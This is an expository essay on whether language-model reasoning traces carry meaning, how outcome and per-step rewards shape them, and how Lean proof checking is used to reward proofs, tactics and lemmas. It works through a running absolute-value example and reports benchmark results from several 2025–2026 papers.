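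A trace can also be incomplete without being wrong. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that calculates two Catalan numbers in each pass and writes down only the second. It would write 1, 5 and 42, which are true in the ordinary sense but only half of the results. Even a full list wouldn't show how the program calculated the numbers. The nth number after the initial 1 is also (2n)!/(n!(n+1)!), so a program could produce the same list without adding up products.

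Levy and colleagues think a reasoning trace's roles as state and as explanation may conflict. As a state, the trace should contain whatever helps the next pass, but as an explanation it should describe what earlier passes did. A sentence can't always do both efficiently, and they leave open whether ordinary language could ever fully do both.

### Should we call it reasoning?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, ask researchers to stop calling traces "reasoning" or "thinking". Much of their evidence comes from their own experiments with swapped and incorrect traces. They claim that traces needn't have an interpretable meaning, not that they never do. A trace may make sense simply because the training text contained similar human working.

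One of their examples is the "aha" in DeepSeek-R1's traces, which DeepSeek presented as a sign of insight. When a person says "aha", something has usually changed in her mind. A model has no lasting internal state of that kind, they argue, and its next pass differs from the previous one only because the text now includes "aha". This is a good reason not to treat the word as a report of a sudden realisation. But if the text is the model's only state, adding a word does change it. Resampling experiments like those of Du and colleagues could test whether "aha" makes the model more likely to check its work.

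They tentatively suggest that a trace works as an addition to the prompt. For a task T and a model, there may be some extra text PA that makes a solution more likely:

P(the model solves T given T + PA) > P(the model solves T given T alone)

Training would then teach the model to produce a suitable PA for each task. Nonsensical strings can make a model respond differently, so the extra text needn't make sense to a reader. But the inequality also allows meaningful text. A correct lemma is extra text that makes a solution more likely, and its content may be why it helps.

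In Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati compares traces to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the exact words hardly matter. His working hypothesis is that models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees, telling the magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would". He dismissed critical papers from the previous summer, and called Apple's results wrong. Those results showed the accuracy of reasoning models collapsing on certain puzzles. He blamed the results on a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and said that models since GPT-5.5 don't have the problem.

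This reply is about how often models get the right answer, but Kambhampati and his colleagues' main claim is about what the text means. They accept that traces improve accuracy. When asked about the OpenAI model that solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, Kambhampati told the magazine that "we are in wondrous times." But better answers don't by themselves show that the steps mean what they appear to mean.

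Bubeck's objection is stronger when applied to the kind of model involved. The experiments with swapped traces used small models, and every researcher the magazine spoke to accepted that negative results from such models may not hold for the newest ones. In the physics study, frontier models' right answers rarely depended on a false step, but the models wrote those solutions for a reader. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw traces. Bubeck invited readers to look at the chain of thought behind the unit distance proof, but OpenAI had released a summary that two experts rewrote with another model's help.

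The two sides also use "reasoning" differently. The magazine defines it as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. Kambhampati and colleagues likewise ask whether the question and the trace lead logically to the solution, so that part of the dispute is about validity. But some of their other arguments are about whether the trace is faithful, which is a separate question.

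In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers misled themselves by giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and then trying to show that it implemented some part of understanding. Levy and colleagues similarly call the tokens "reasoning tokens" and use "reasoning text" only for the same tokens as an English reader interprets them.

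### Does outcome reward change the language?

An outcome reward doesn't directly favour ordinary language, so we might expect traces to drift away from it. The best-known example is DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Kambhampati and colleagues report that its traces mixed English and Chinese, and that DeepSeek used additional data and filtering to reduce this in the released model, R1. They say accuracy fell when DeepSeek retrained the model on carefully chosen English traces, with no measured improvement in the traces' validity. They conclude that making traces readable lowers accuracy. But the retraining changed the data as well as the language, so the drop in accuracy may not be due to the language.

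The language rewards in DeepSeek's later recipes suggest that its developers didn't expect accuracy rewards alone to keep traces in one language.

Mixing languages doesn't necessarily change what a step means. Bilingual people often switch languages mid-sentence, and a Chinese word for "midpoint" has as much public history as the English one. An illegible passage is a harder case because, on Lederman and Mahowald's account, its individual words could still inherit their meanings, but the passage as a whole might not, since nobody could understand it. The passage could still have a meaning through its use if later passes relied on it systematically. A private code like the one in the Catalan example would differ from both cases because the text could look normal.

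The step advantage shows which of these changes outcome rewards would allow. Suppose a model adds 10 to the numbers it writes in 1% of its attempts and subtracts 10 when reading them in 2% of attempts, regardless of how it wrote them. If every mismatch leads to a wrong answer, ordinary numbers succeed 98% of the time and shifted numbers 2% of the time. The average success rate is 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.9704, so writing shifted numbers has an advantage of 0.02 − 0.9704, or about −0.95, and training would quickly remove the habit. A new code has a positive advantage only if the model already reads it correctly more than half the time.

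Switching to Chinese is different from inventing a private code, because the model can already read both languages. If it succeeds equally often with either, the reward favors neither, and the mixture can drift. This would explain why language mixing is easier to produce. The argument isn't conclusive, because the same weights control reading and writing, so a single update could change both. But the model also has to read the numbers in the question and write its final answer in the ordinary way, which makes a complete change of code less likely.

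Levy and colleagues hypothesize that the first stage of training may also keep traces close to their ordinary meaning. They reason that a model trained on enormous amounts of human text may store information most easily in the way people write it, and that an elaborate code would take extra computation. Kambhampati and colleagues instead expect whatever readability traces have to fade as developers rely more on outcome rewards. They would accept this, and even suggest letting models use vectors that don't correspond to any word, which improved accuracy in some experiments.

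Kambhampati and colleagues also describe studies in which people rated how easy different kinds of traces were to follow. DeepSeek-R1's long, meandering traces got the lowest ratings, but models trained to imitate them were more accurate than those trained on the traces people found clearest. This shows that readable traces aren't always the most useful for training. But R1's words hadn't necessarily acquired new meanings, because a long trace full of false starts can be tiring to read even when every sentence means what it says.

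## What does checking every step of a formal proof add?

Human readers and model judges can miss a bad step in a long trace. If a model writes its proof in a formal language instead, a program called a proof assistant can check every line. Lean is one such program, and many AI systems now write proofs for it.

### From statement to proof

*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) explains that Lean treats every theorem as a type and a proof of the theorem as an object of that type. Programmers use types to prevent errors such as adding a number to a name. Lean's types can also express mathematical statements, so checking a proof means checking that an object has the type its author claims.

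To say that the least value of |x−1| + |x−4| is 3, we need two claims: the expression is never below 3, and some x makes it equal to 3. Here is one way to write the statement and a proof that follows Trace A:

```
theorem least_value :
    (∀ x : ℝ, 3 ≤ |x - 1| + |x - 4|) ∧
    (∃ x : ℝ, |x - 1| + |x - 4| = 3) := by
  constructor
  · intro x
    rcases lt_or_ge x 1 with h | h
    · linarith [neg_le_abs (x - 1), neg_le_abs (x - 4)]
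    · rcases le_or_gt x 4 with k | k
      · linarith [le_abs_self (x - 1), neg_le_abs (x - 4)]
      · linarith [le_abs_self (x - 1), le_abs_self (x - 4)]
  · use 1
    norm_num
```

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", ∧ means "and", and ℝ is the set of real numbers. The statement ends at ":= by". The lines after it are tactics, which are commands that prove the current goal or reduce it to simpler ones.

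Lean keeps a proof state, which lists the current hypotheses and the remaining goals. At the start, the state has no hypotheses and one goal, the whole statement. The tactic "constructor" splits this goal into the two claims. For the first claim, "intro x" introduces an arbitrary real number x, and the goal becomes 3 ≤ |x−1| + |x−4|. The next line splits that goal into two copies, one with the hypothesis x < 1 and the other with x ≥ 1. A later line splits the second copy at x = 4.

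The tactic "linarith" closes a goal that follows by linear arithmetic from the hypotheses and the facts in brackets. Here, those facts are that a number's absolute value is at least the number and at least its negative. For x below 1, |x−1| ≥ 1 − x and |x−4| ≥ 4 − x, so the sum is at least 5 − 2x, which is more than 3. In the other two cases, the lower bounds are 3 and 2x − 5, as in Trace A. For the second claim, "use 1" supplies x = 1, and "norm_num" checks that 0 + 3 = 3.

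Lean translates these tactics into a single proof object, a stage called elaboration. A small program called the kernel then checks the object, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes. Tactics such as "linarith" are complicated and may contain bugs, but the kernel still checks the proof objects they produce.

### What happens to Traces B and C

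To translate Trace B into Lean, a model would have to state the trace's lemma precisely: if |x−1| + |x−4| = 3, then x = 5/2. No sequence of tactics can prove this, because x = 2 also gives 3, so Lean would report an error inside the lemma's proof and reject the file. Trace B has another gap that someone reading it in English might overlook. Evaluating the expression at 2.5 shows that it can equal 3, but not that it can't be lower, so the first claim would remain unproved even without the lemma.

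Trace C fails differently because it omits the case x < 1. Splitting at 1 creates a goal for that case anyway, and Lean reports an unsolved goal if the model never closes it. If the model instead splits only into its own two cases, it has to prove that every real number is at least 1, which is false. In both versions, the tactics for the other cases are valid.

Lean accepts true steps that a proof doesn't need. We could add a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 after "intro x", and the theorem would still pass. The case split in the proof above is also unnecessary, because |x−1| ≥ x − 1 and |x−4| ≥ 4 − x hold for every x. Their right sides add up to 3, so the middle "linarith" line would have proved the first claim by itself.

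A tactic can be sound and still leave a goal that can't be proved. Since |x−4| is never negative, it would be enough to show that 3 ≤ |x−1|. Lean lets a model replace the original goal with this one because the original follows from it. But the new goal is false at x = 2, so the model can't finish the proof unless it goes back. In the terms of the earlier sections, the step is valid but has a very negative step advantage. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) draws the same distinction. Lean guarantees that each tactic without an error is locally sound, but the proof is complete only if the whole sequence closes every goal.

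Lean's standard for a valid step is at least closer to a mathematician's than the one used in the dependency check on the manatee problem. Lean would accept A + w in place of Q + w if the model justified the substitution with the equation Q = A, which would be among the hypotheses.

Lean can't check whether the theorem is the one we meant. *AIProver* (2026), which covers translating informal proofs into Lean, separates these checks. Lean certifies that the code is well formed and that the proof contains no placeholder such as "sorry", a command that closes any goal without proving it. A separate judge has to decide whether the formal statement matches the original, with no extra assumptions or missing conditions. If we left out the second half of our theorem, a model could give 2 as the least value and prove only that the expression is never below 2.

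The formal statement also usually contains the answer. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a training prompt in which the problem of finding the value of 11⁵ − 5·11⁴ + 10·11³ − 10·11² + 5·11 − 1 is followed by a theorem stating that the value is 100,000, so the model has to justify the answer but doesn't have to find it.

### Four ways to reward a proof

Reinforcement learning can use these checks in several ways. The table compares them with the alternatives for the running example.

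| What gets the reward | False lemma (Trace B) | Missing case (Trace C) | True but irrelevant line |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final answer | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Each informal step, scored by a person or a trained model | Loses credit if the marker spots it | Loses credit if the marker asks whether the cases are exhaustive | Often earns credit for being correct |
| A whole formal proof, with one verdict | The proof fails, and every step shares the blame | The proof fails, and every step shares the blame | Shares the credit if the proof passes |
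| Each tactic in a formal proof | Lean locates the error | Lean reports an open goal, though no single tactic need be wrong | Lean accepts the tactic |

The last column is much the same throughout because a check for correctness isn't a check for relevance.

### Marking steps written in English

Researchers first tried process rewards on informal mathematics, since that is what most models write. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026), a 2022 study of process- and outcome-based feedback on word problems found that training on outcomes needed fewer labels but often produced "flaky" reasoning, while supervising the steps greatly reduced errors in the trace. A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* defined a step's reward as its correctness, which required a great deal of human labelling.

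Later methods replaced the human markers, and some changed what the reward measured. Kim and Yun describe Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method that scores a step by the proportion of continuations from it that reach the right answer. This score estimates the value after the step, so it rewards useful steps whether or not they are true. The midpoint lemma would score 0.9, because the model in the earlier example succeeded from it nine times out of ten.

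Palandye and colleagues used GRPO to compare the two kinds of reward on a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for traces more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They also tried mixtures of the two rewards.

| Reward | Right answers on the test set | Valid traces on 45 questions |
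|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% | not measured |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | not measured |

Accuracy was nearly ten points higher with the process reward than with the outcome reward. According to the abstract, process rewards also lead to more valid steps, but only 22% of the process-only model's traces were logically well formed, compared with 40% of the outcome-only model's. The process-only traces were also longer, and a GPT-4o judge often found contradictions in them. The reward checked each calculation separately against a reference, so a model could be rewarded for several correct calculations and still contradict itself. This suggests that a process reward improves only what it measures, though each figure comes from a single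 training run and 45 questions are too few to say much about validity.

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) reports no success with process rewards. Liu and colleagues trained models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on synthetic deduction problems. In one set, the model had to work out the price of a dish from a chain of comparisons with other dishes, and half of the problems lacked a necessary fact, so their correct answer was "Unknown". The researchers split the traces into steps by sentence, by line and by explicit tags. They scored the steps with a model judge, rules that checked the intermediate values, and measures of the model's uncertainty. They also tried different ways of combining these scores with the outcome reward.

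None of the designs gave the models a useful signal. Liu and colleagues say it was extremely hard to design a suitable reward for each step, and that any plausible reward suited only one kind of problem. They don't give scores for these attempts, so we can't tell how close any came to working.

Adding a correct worked solution to each group of responses, as though the model had written it, did work. With ordinary GRPO, all three models learned to answer "Unknown" to every question about prices, which was right half the time. When every response in a group fails in the same way, they all get the same reward, so the response advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With the worked solution included, the 1.7-billion-parameter model got 99.3% of the problems right. It learned good steps from the worked solutions, without anyone scoring the steps it wrote itself.

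Unlike a rule, a trained marker can score any step, but it may give a high score to a wrong step that is fluently written. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to find the greatest value of (wx + xy + yz)/(w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. The model assumed that all four numbers were equal and answered 3/4, but the right answer is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The solution was neatly argued apart from this false assumption, and a trained marker gave it 0.736.

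Rezaei Ravari and colleagues deal with this by comparing wrong responses only with one another. The wrong responses in this group scored 0.643 on average, so the solution gets a bonus of 0.736 − 0.643 = 0.093 instead of 0.736. The bonuses for wrong responses therefore average zero, and the marker only ranks these responses against one another. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way, with eight responses per problem, solved 74.9% of 500 MATH problems, against 69.7% for outcome-only training with sixteen. So an unreliable marker can still help if the final answer limits its effect on the reward.

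### A score for every tactic

Lean can check individual proof steps, so a person or trained model no longer has to mark them. Kim and Yun used Lean's checks to train two 7-billion-parameter models, which wrote Lean proofs without any informal reasoning first. Each model wrote four proofs per theorem, and Lean had 15 seconds to check each one. If a proof passed, every tactic in it scored 1. If it failed, each tactic before the first error scored −0.05, and the tactic with the error and all later ones scored −0.1.

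Kim and Yun call this last rule first-error propagation. They argue that each tactic a language model writes depends on the text before it, so nothing after an error counts as valid reasoning. But the rule also penalises good tactics. If a model made a mistake in the case x < 1 of our theorem, its later proof that x = 1 gives 3 would score −0.1, even though that goal is separate and the mistake doesn't make the proof any worse.

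To turn a score into an advantage, they subtract the proportion of the group's proofs that passed. They add this tactic advantage to the usual response advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic, which normally belongs to its name ("intro", "apply" and so on) and does most to determine the strategy. If one of the four proofs passes, the response advantage is +1.73 for that proof and −0.58 for the others, as when two of eight responses are right. The first tokens then get the following totals:

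| Position of the tactic | Tactic score | Tactic advantage | Total on first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the proof that passed | 1 | +0.75 | +2.48 |
| In a failed proof, before the first error | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| In a failed proof, from the first error on | −0.1 | −0.35 | −0.93 |

In this group, training discourages a Lean-verified tactic almost as strongly as a rejected one. Whether the whole proof succeeds makes far more difference, and an irrelevant line in the successful proof gets the full +2.48. So the tactic scores locate errors, but they add only a small correction to an outcome reward.

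Kim and Yun tested the models on MiniF2F, a set of formal competition problems, and ProofNet, which draws on undergraduate textbooks. A model solved a problem if at least one of its 64 attempts passed. These are the results for the first model, STP-Lean:

| Training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Outcome reward only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Tactic scores only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
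| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% |
| Both, with −0.1 for every tactic in a failed proof | 58.7% | 18.1% |

The combined method raised the MiniF2F score from 56.7% to 59.2%, but the outcome reward alone produced about half of that gain. The remaining 1.3 points amount to about three of the 244 test problems. On ProofNet, nothing improved on the starting model. With 32 attempts, the combined method beat the outcome reward on both sets, by 1.4 and 1.2 points. For the second model, based on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, it led outcome-only training by 0.4 to 1 point in every comparison. The gains are fairly consistent but small, and the individual figures typically vary by about half a point.

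The last row of the table shows the effect of removing Lean's distinction between sound and faulty tactics. The score fell by half a point on MiniF2F and almost a point on ProofNet. With 32 attempts, though, removing the distinction raised the MiniF2F score from 57.1% to 57.7% and lowered the ProofNet score from 18.6% to 17.6%. Other details mattered more. When Kim and Yun put the tactic advantage on every token of a tactic instead of only the first, the MiniF2F score at 64 attempts fell to 57.8%, about the same as with the outcome reward alone. Without first-error propagation, it fell to 58.2%.

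They explain the scores with an idealised model in which the chance of completing a proof rises with every tactic that passes and drops to zero at the first error. They present this as a way of thinking about the method, not as a guarantee. The model leaves out valid tactics that don't lead to a proof, such as replacing our goal with 3 ≤ |x−1|, which would lower the chance of success without causing an error.

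Kim and Yun's example of a failed proof is of this kind. The first problem of the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for all functions f on the whole numbers such that f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). The model substituted nine pairs of small numbers, simplified the results, and called "omega", a tactic for linear arithmetic on whole numbers. The proof failed there because the remaining goal involved an unknown function and claims about every whole number, which "omega" can't handle. Every earlier tactic was sound. Kim and Yun say their method doesn't penalise the earlier steps, but their formula gives each one −0.05, compared with −0.1 for "omega".

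Ji and colleagues tried to reward progress as well as soundness. Their 7-billion-parameter model got a reward for a successful proof, plus a bonus for one of several features calculated from Lean's records. One bonus measured the fraction of open goals each tactic eliminated. If g is the number of goals before a tactic and g′ the number after it, the bonus is 1 − g′/g, or zero if that is negative. Closing one of two goals gets 0.5. In our theorem, "constructor" is a natural first move, but it gets no bonus because it turns one goal into two.

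Rewarding only success raised the model's MiniF2F score from 63.1% to 68.4%. Adding the bonus for closing goals gave 67.2%, and a bonus for using powerful automatic tactics gave 68.0%. A bonus based on the number of tactics did slightly better, at 69.2%. The number of goals left is a poor measure of progress, because one hard goal may be much further from a proof than three easy ones.

Lean's messages were more useful to this model as information. During its reasoning, the model could submit a proof, read the error message, and try again. In one proof that a nonzero rational number times an irrational number is irrational, it first showed that the rational number was nonzero when regarded as a real number, but the lemma it was using required the same fact about the number as a rational. Lean reported the mismatch, and the model used the original hypothesis instead. One round of such corrections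 raised the score from 64.7% to 68.4%. With a stronger starting model, the score rose only from 75.4% to 76.6%.

### Lemmas in current provers

Most of the strongest provers use Lean to check lemmas or tactics as they work, but in training they are rewarded for finished proofs. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system, proposes one tactic at a time and gets a new proof state from Lean after each. In 2024 it solved three problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 breaks a theorem into subgoals, and Kimina-Prover alternates informal reasoning with pieces of Lean code. According to Kim and Yun, both were trained using Lean to verify whole proofs.

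*Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a ByteDance system that proves lemmas before the main theorem. To prove that 1 + 2 = 3, for example, it might first prove the lemmas 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + (1 + 1) = 3, and then combine them. Lean can check each lemma separately, and the system can store lemmas and reuse them in other attempts. In training, however, the reward is 1 if the main theorem passes and 0 if it doesn't, with a penalty for failing to write lemmas first, so the model earns nothing for a correct lemma alone.

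On the hardest problems, Seed-Prover starts with about 5,000 conjectures and tries to prove or disprove each one. The conjectures it proves become lemmas, several thousand of them after a few days. The system ranks these lemmas by how often attempts to prove them succeed, how long their proofs are, and how relevant a language model judges them to be. It discards irrelevant lemmas and those with short proofs, and gives a few hundred of the rest to the prover. Lemmas that are hard to prove often turn out to be crucial. Lean checks that each lemma's proof is correct, but not whether the lemma is useful. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad.

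Its successor, described in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), works through a proof lemma by lemma. The model can submit a lemma to Lean, search a library of known theorems or run a calculation, and lemmas stay available once Lean has accepted them. The reward is +1 for a complete verified proof and −1 otherwise. The training algorithm estimates an advantage at each token, so different parts of a response can get different credit, but the reward doesn't include Lean's results on individual lemmas. Over more than 1,000 training steps, the model's success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. Its tool calls fell from about fifteen to ten per problem, and its output fell from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000. Rewarding only the finished proof can therefore reduce unnecessary work, even though the reward doesn't identify which steps are unnecessary.

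A second model in the same system plans proofs by writing a sketch, a Lean file that derives the main theorem from lemmas the model hasn't proved yet. Each lemma ends with "sorry", so Lean checks only whether the theorem follows from them. A sketch of our theorem could therefore pass by using the false midpoint lemma. If we assume that 3 is attained only at 2.5, then since it is also attained at 2, we get 2 = 2.5, a contradiction from which Lean would accept a proof of anything.

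To prevent this, another model looks for mistakes in each lemma, and a sketch with any false lemma gets a reward of −1. Otherwise the sketch gets +1 if Lean accepts its structure, it has at least three lemmas, and a language model scores it at least 0.7 on features such as how much easier the lemmas are than the original theorem. Refuting lemmas took fewer resources with a natural-language prover than with a formal one. So the reward for choosing lemmas depends on fallible judges, even in a system designed around Lean. But when the system runs, Lean must verify every lemma before the proof counts. The system solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates.

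Other systems have since solved all twelve, and formal proofs are now far longer than those for competition problems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Gauss, a system from the company Math, Inc., wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify the sphere packing proofs that won a Fields Medal.

### The thinking before the code

In most of these systems, the model also writes ordinary English that Lean doesn't check. Seed-Prover 1.5 starts by reasoning in natural language, and may have an informal proof in its prompt. The model that Ji and colleagues trained writes a long chain of thought around its Lean code, and its reward depends only on the format of the response and whether the final code passes. Lean can't check a lemma that the model states in English unless the model also formalises it.

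Suppose a model begins by writing that |x−1| + |x−4| has its minimum only at 2.5, then writes the Lean proof above with 5/2 in place of 1. The proof passes because the expression equals 3 at 5/2, and the false sentence gets credit along with the code. The same thing happens in Trace B, except that the final answer here is a verified proof. The proof rules out a lucky result, since the theorem must be true, but nothing checks the claim that the minimum occurs only at 2.5. Whether Lean's checks could give meaning even to the lines they do cover is a separate question.

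Formal checking also indirectly affects the model's English reasoning. A false idea there is more likely to cause a failure when the model has to turn it into Lean, because the formal version won't pass. A model that tried to use "only" in its proof would get stuck, and training would favour responses without the word. This pressure is stronger than that from rewarding the final answer, 3, but it also works through the step's effect on the result.

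Kim and Yun avoided the problem by training models that wrote only Lean code, so that every tactic had a score. This makes their experiment unusually clean, but it leaves out the long informal reasoning that most strong provers rely on. They describe designing fine-grained rewards for that reasoning as an open problem.

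## Does checking steps give them content or only certify them?

When Lean accepts a line, it certifies that the line follows from the hypotheses at that point in the proof. Whether the check also helps the line represent something depends on how the result is used. Checking proofs only after training sorts the model's output without changing the model. If the results feed into the training reward, they change how the model writes its steps. If they determine which lemmas stay available, as in *Seed-Prover 1.5*, they also change what the model can do with a step. Theories that derive a step's content from success or selection depend on changes like these.

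### What a check on each step adds

With outcome rewards, we could not say what counts as success for a middle step without assuming the truth conditions we wanted to explain. Checking steps with Lean avoids this circularity, because we can describe a program that accepts or rejects lines without mentioning what the lines mean.

The check also separates models that receive the same outcome reward. In the temperature example, one model wrote "rate = +3" and "time = +2" by mistake, and another wrote the same steps because it counted falls as positive and measured time backwards. In Lean, the problem would supply the hypotheses r = −3 and t = −2. The first model can't prove r = 3, so its errors no longer cancel. The second has to write −r = 3 and −t = 2, which Lean accepts and which make its convention visible.

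Checking steps also makes suppositions easier to interpret. In the proof that √2 is irrational, √2 = p/q appears in the proof state as a hypothesis, and each later line passes the check if it follows from that hypothesis. The success of the refutation therefore no longer suggests that the supposition means its opposite.

General lemmas were hard to tell apart by their truth because they are true in every problem. Checking gives them different success conditions, because a lemma passes only if the model also supplies a working proof, and a proof about even squares won't prove a lemma about primes. But these conditions concern proofs more than numbers. A line passes if its tactic proves the statement from the given hypotheses within the time limit, so a true lemma can fail because the tactic is too weak.

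Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a language model learns a distinction only if it improves the model's predictions. We can apply the same idea to rewards. On simple problems, the word "only" in the midpoint lemma never affects an outcome reward. But if the model has to prove the lemma, it succeeds without the word and fails with it.

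A step can also count as wrong even when the whole attempt succeeds. A model that submits lemmas separately might have the midpoint lemma rejected and then prove the theorem another way. Rewarding the finished proof would give the false lemma part of the credit, but rewarding each lemma separately would not.

Existing training does little to give steps content. Kim and Yun gave every tactic in a successful proof the same score. In failed proofs they penalised sound tactics too, but half as much as faulty ones. The argument that checking gives steps content therefore depends on a stronger step reward than theirs.

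### Lines that pass without saying much

A model rewarded for each accepted line could learn to add a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 to everything it writes. The proof always passes, so the model doesn't have to keep track of the problem. An irrelevant line can still be true, as defenders of content can point out, but this doesn't show that the check gave the line its truth condition. On Shea's account, a correlation between the model's states and the problem would have to explain why the line passes. No such correlation explains it here, because the line passes whatever the problem is. A check can contribute content only where the model might have failed it.

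A deeper objection is that a checker enforces rules without determining what the symbols are about. Shea notes that we can build a machine whose operations obey logical rules and so preserve truth, but this doesn't explain how its symbols get their meaning without an outside interpreter. Lean would accept the proof about |x−1| + |x−4| whether x stood for a length, a time or a sum of money.

In pure mathematics, a proof may not need to single out one system of objects as the real numbers, since any system that behaves like them is arguably as good as any other. A model's states can also carry information about the proof itself. Numbers have no causes or effects, but the open goals in a Lean proof are data in a computer's memory, and they affect whether the next tactic passes. So the first content that step checking supplies may be something like "the case x < 1 is still open", which is about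 the proof rather than about numbers. In a word problem, Lean's checks don't connect r with the temperature outside, because that connection depends on how the problem was translated into Lean.

### Correct about the wrong thing

Translations are often wrong. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) gives the example of a textbook exercise that asks for a proof that 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n is not an integer. The reference version in Lean instead adds n copies of 1/(n+2), which equals n/(n+2). For n = 4, the sum is 13/12 in the exercise and 2/3 in the Lean version. The Lean version is much easier to prove, because n/(n+2) lies between 0 and 1 for every positive n. A model could prove it with every step valid without proving anything about the sum in the exercise.

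The measured rate of such mistakes depends on what counts as one.

| Formal statements | Result |
|---|---|
| miniF2F, written by people | 16.4% had errors of meaning |
| ProofNet, written by people | 38.5% had errors of meaning |
| miniF2F, counting simplifications | More than half differed from the original problem |
| 50 theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics* | 11 had mistakes after expert review |

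The first two figures come from Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ReForm*. The third comes from Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, who also counted statements that made a problem easier, for instance by covering only part of it. Kim and Yun tested their models on versions of these two benchmarks.

The *Annals* figure is the most striking, because mathematicians experienced in Lean spent ten months writing those statements and then reviewed each one. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) reports that audits with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes in 11 of them. In seven others, the published theorem itself was false because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. The team fixed everything before release, and nobody has reported a further mistake.

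Lean's conventions cause some errors. Its natural numbers include no negatives, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero also gives zero. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks for such hazards on about 10,000 problems from five benchmarks and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. Only 398 came with a mechanical proof that something was wrong, and many of the problems are copies of one another, so these numbers don't give an error rate.

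Truncated subtraction is also a test case for theories of meaning. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so Lean accepts (2 − 3) + 3 = 3, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. A model trained on Lean code has learned both Lean's minus sign and the ordinary one, so the sign's meaning in its training text can match its rewarded use. The two can conflict when the model takes the sign from a word problem about debts, where the answer may be negative.

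The best reply to the objection from mistranslation is that a proof must be about something to be correct about the wrong thing. The formal lines in the example are about n/(n+2). Mistranslation breaks the link between those lines and the exercise, so the objection is strongest against the hope that Lean will give content to the English problem or the English trace.

Checking can expose some mistranslations, but mainly those that make a statement false. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise statistical learning theory, three false goals passed several rounds of AI checking. The AI agent kept failing to prove them and suggested increasingly large changes to the proofs, until a person found counterexamples. A mistranslated statement that is true but too easy would not cause these repeated failures.

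### What counts as one step

A single Lean tactic can replace many ordinary steps. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) describes two common ones. "simp" repeatedly rewrites a goal using lemmas that the library's authors have tagged for this purpose. "grind" assumes that the goal is false and derives consequences from tagged lemmas and the hypotheses until it reaches a contradiction. *Computer Science as Infrastructure* (2026), on a Lean library for computer science, reports that proofs became 7.1 lines shorter on average when developers added "grind" to them. This average covers only a small group, since 314 of the 338 declarations that use "grind" had it from the start.

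The unit of content therefore depends partly on the library. Our proof of the least value used three cases, but a single well-chosen "linarith" line could prove the same claim without cases. If a model writes only that line, rewarding each tactic can't give content to a case split. A library update might also break that line, even though the mathematics hasn't changed.

Developers also choose how to divide the proof state. *NanoProof* (2026) separates a state into its goals so that the prover can work on each one alone. In a theorem about when a product of two natural numbers is zero, treating each number as either zero or the successor of another number produces four goals, which the prover's models would otherwise assess together. Some goals can't be separated because they share an unknown.

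But human proofs vary in the same way. One author writes "clearly" where another gives half a page, and someone who uses a calculator needn't represent the digits it carries. On Shea's account, contents belong to the parts the system actually uses, so the intermediate results inside "grind" would belong to Lean's computation and not to the model. Powerful tactics reduce how much content the model's own steps need, but they don't show that the remaining steps have none.

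### The English around the proof

Most provers also write English, which Lean doesn't check. *FaithSieve* (2026) tries to extend the check to informal proofs by dividing them into small changes of proof state and translating each change into Lean. A successful proof counts as evidence only if the Lean statement faithfully represents the intended change. A failed proof or a timeout counts as inconclusive.

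A check can succeed on a statement that differs from the one in the text. *LeanSide* (2026) discusses the need for translation systems to avoid silently changing or repairing a user's meaning. If a translator dropped "only" from the midpoint lemma, Lean would accept the result, but the model's sentence would still be false.

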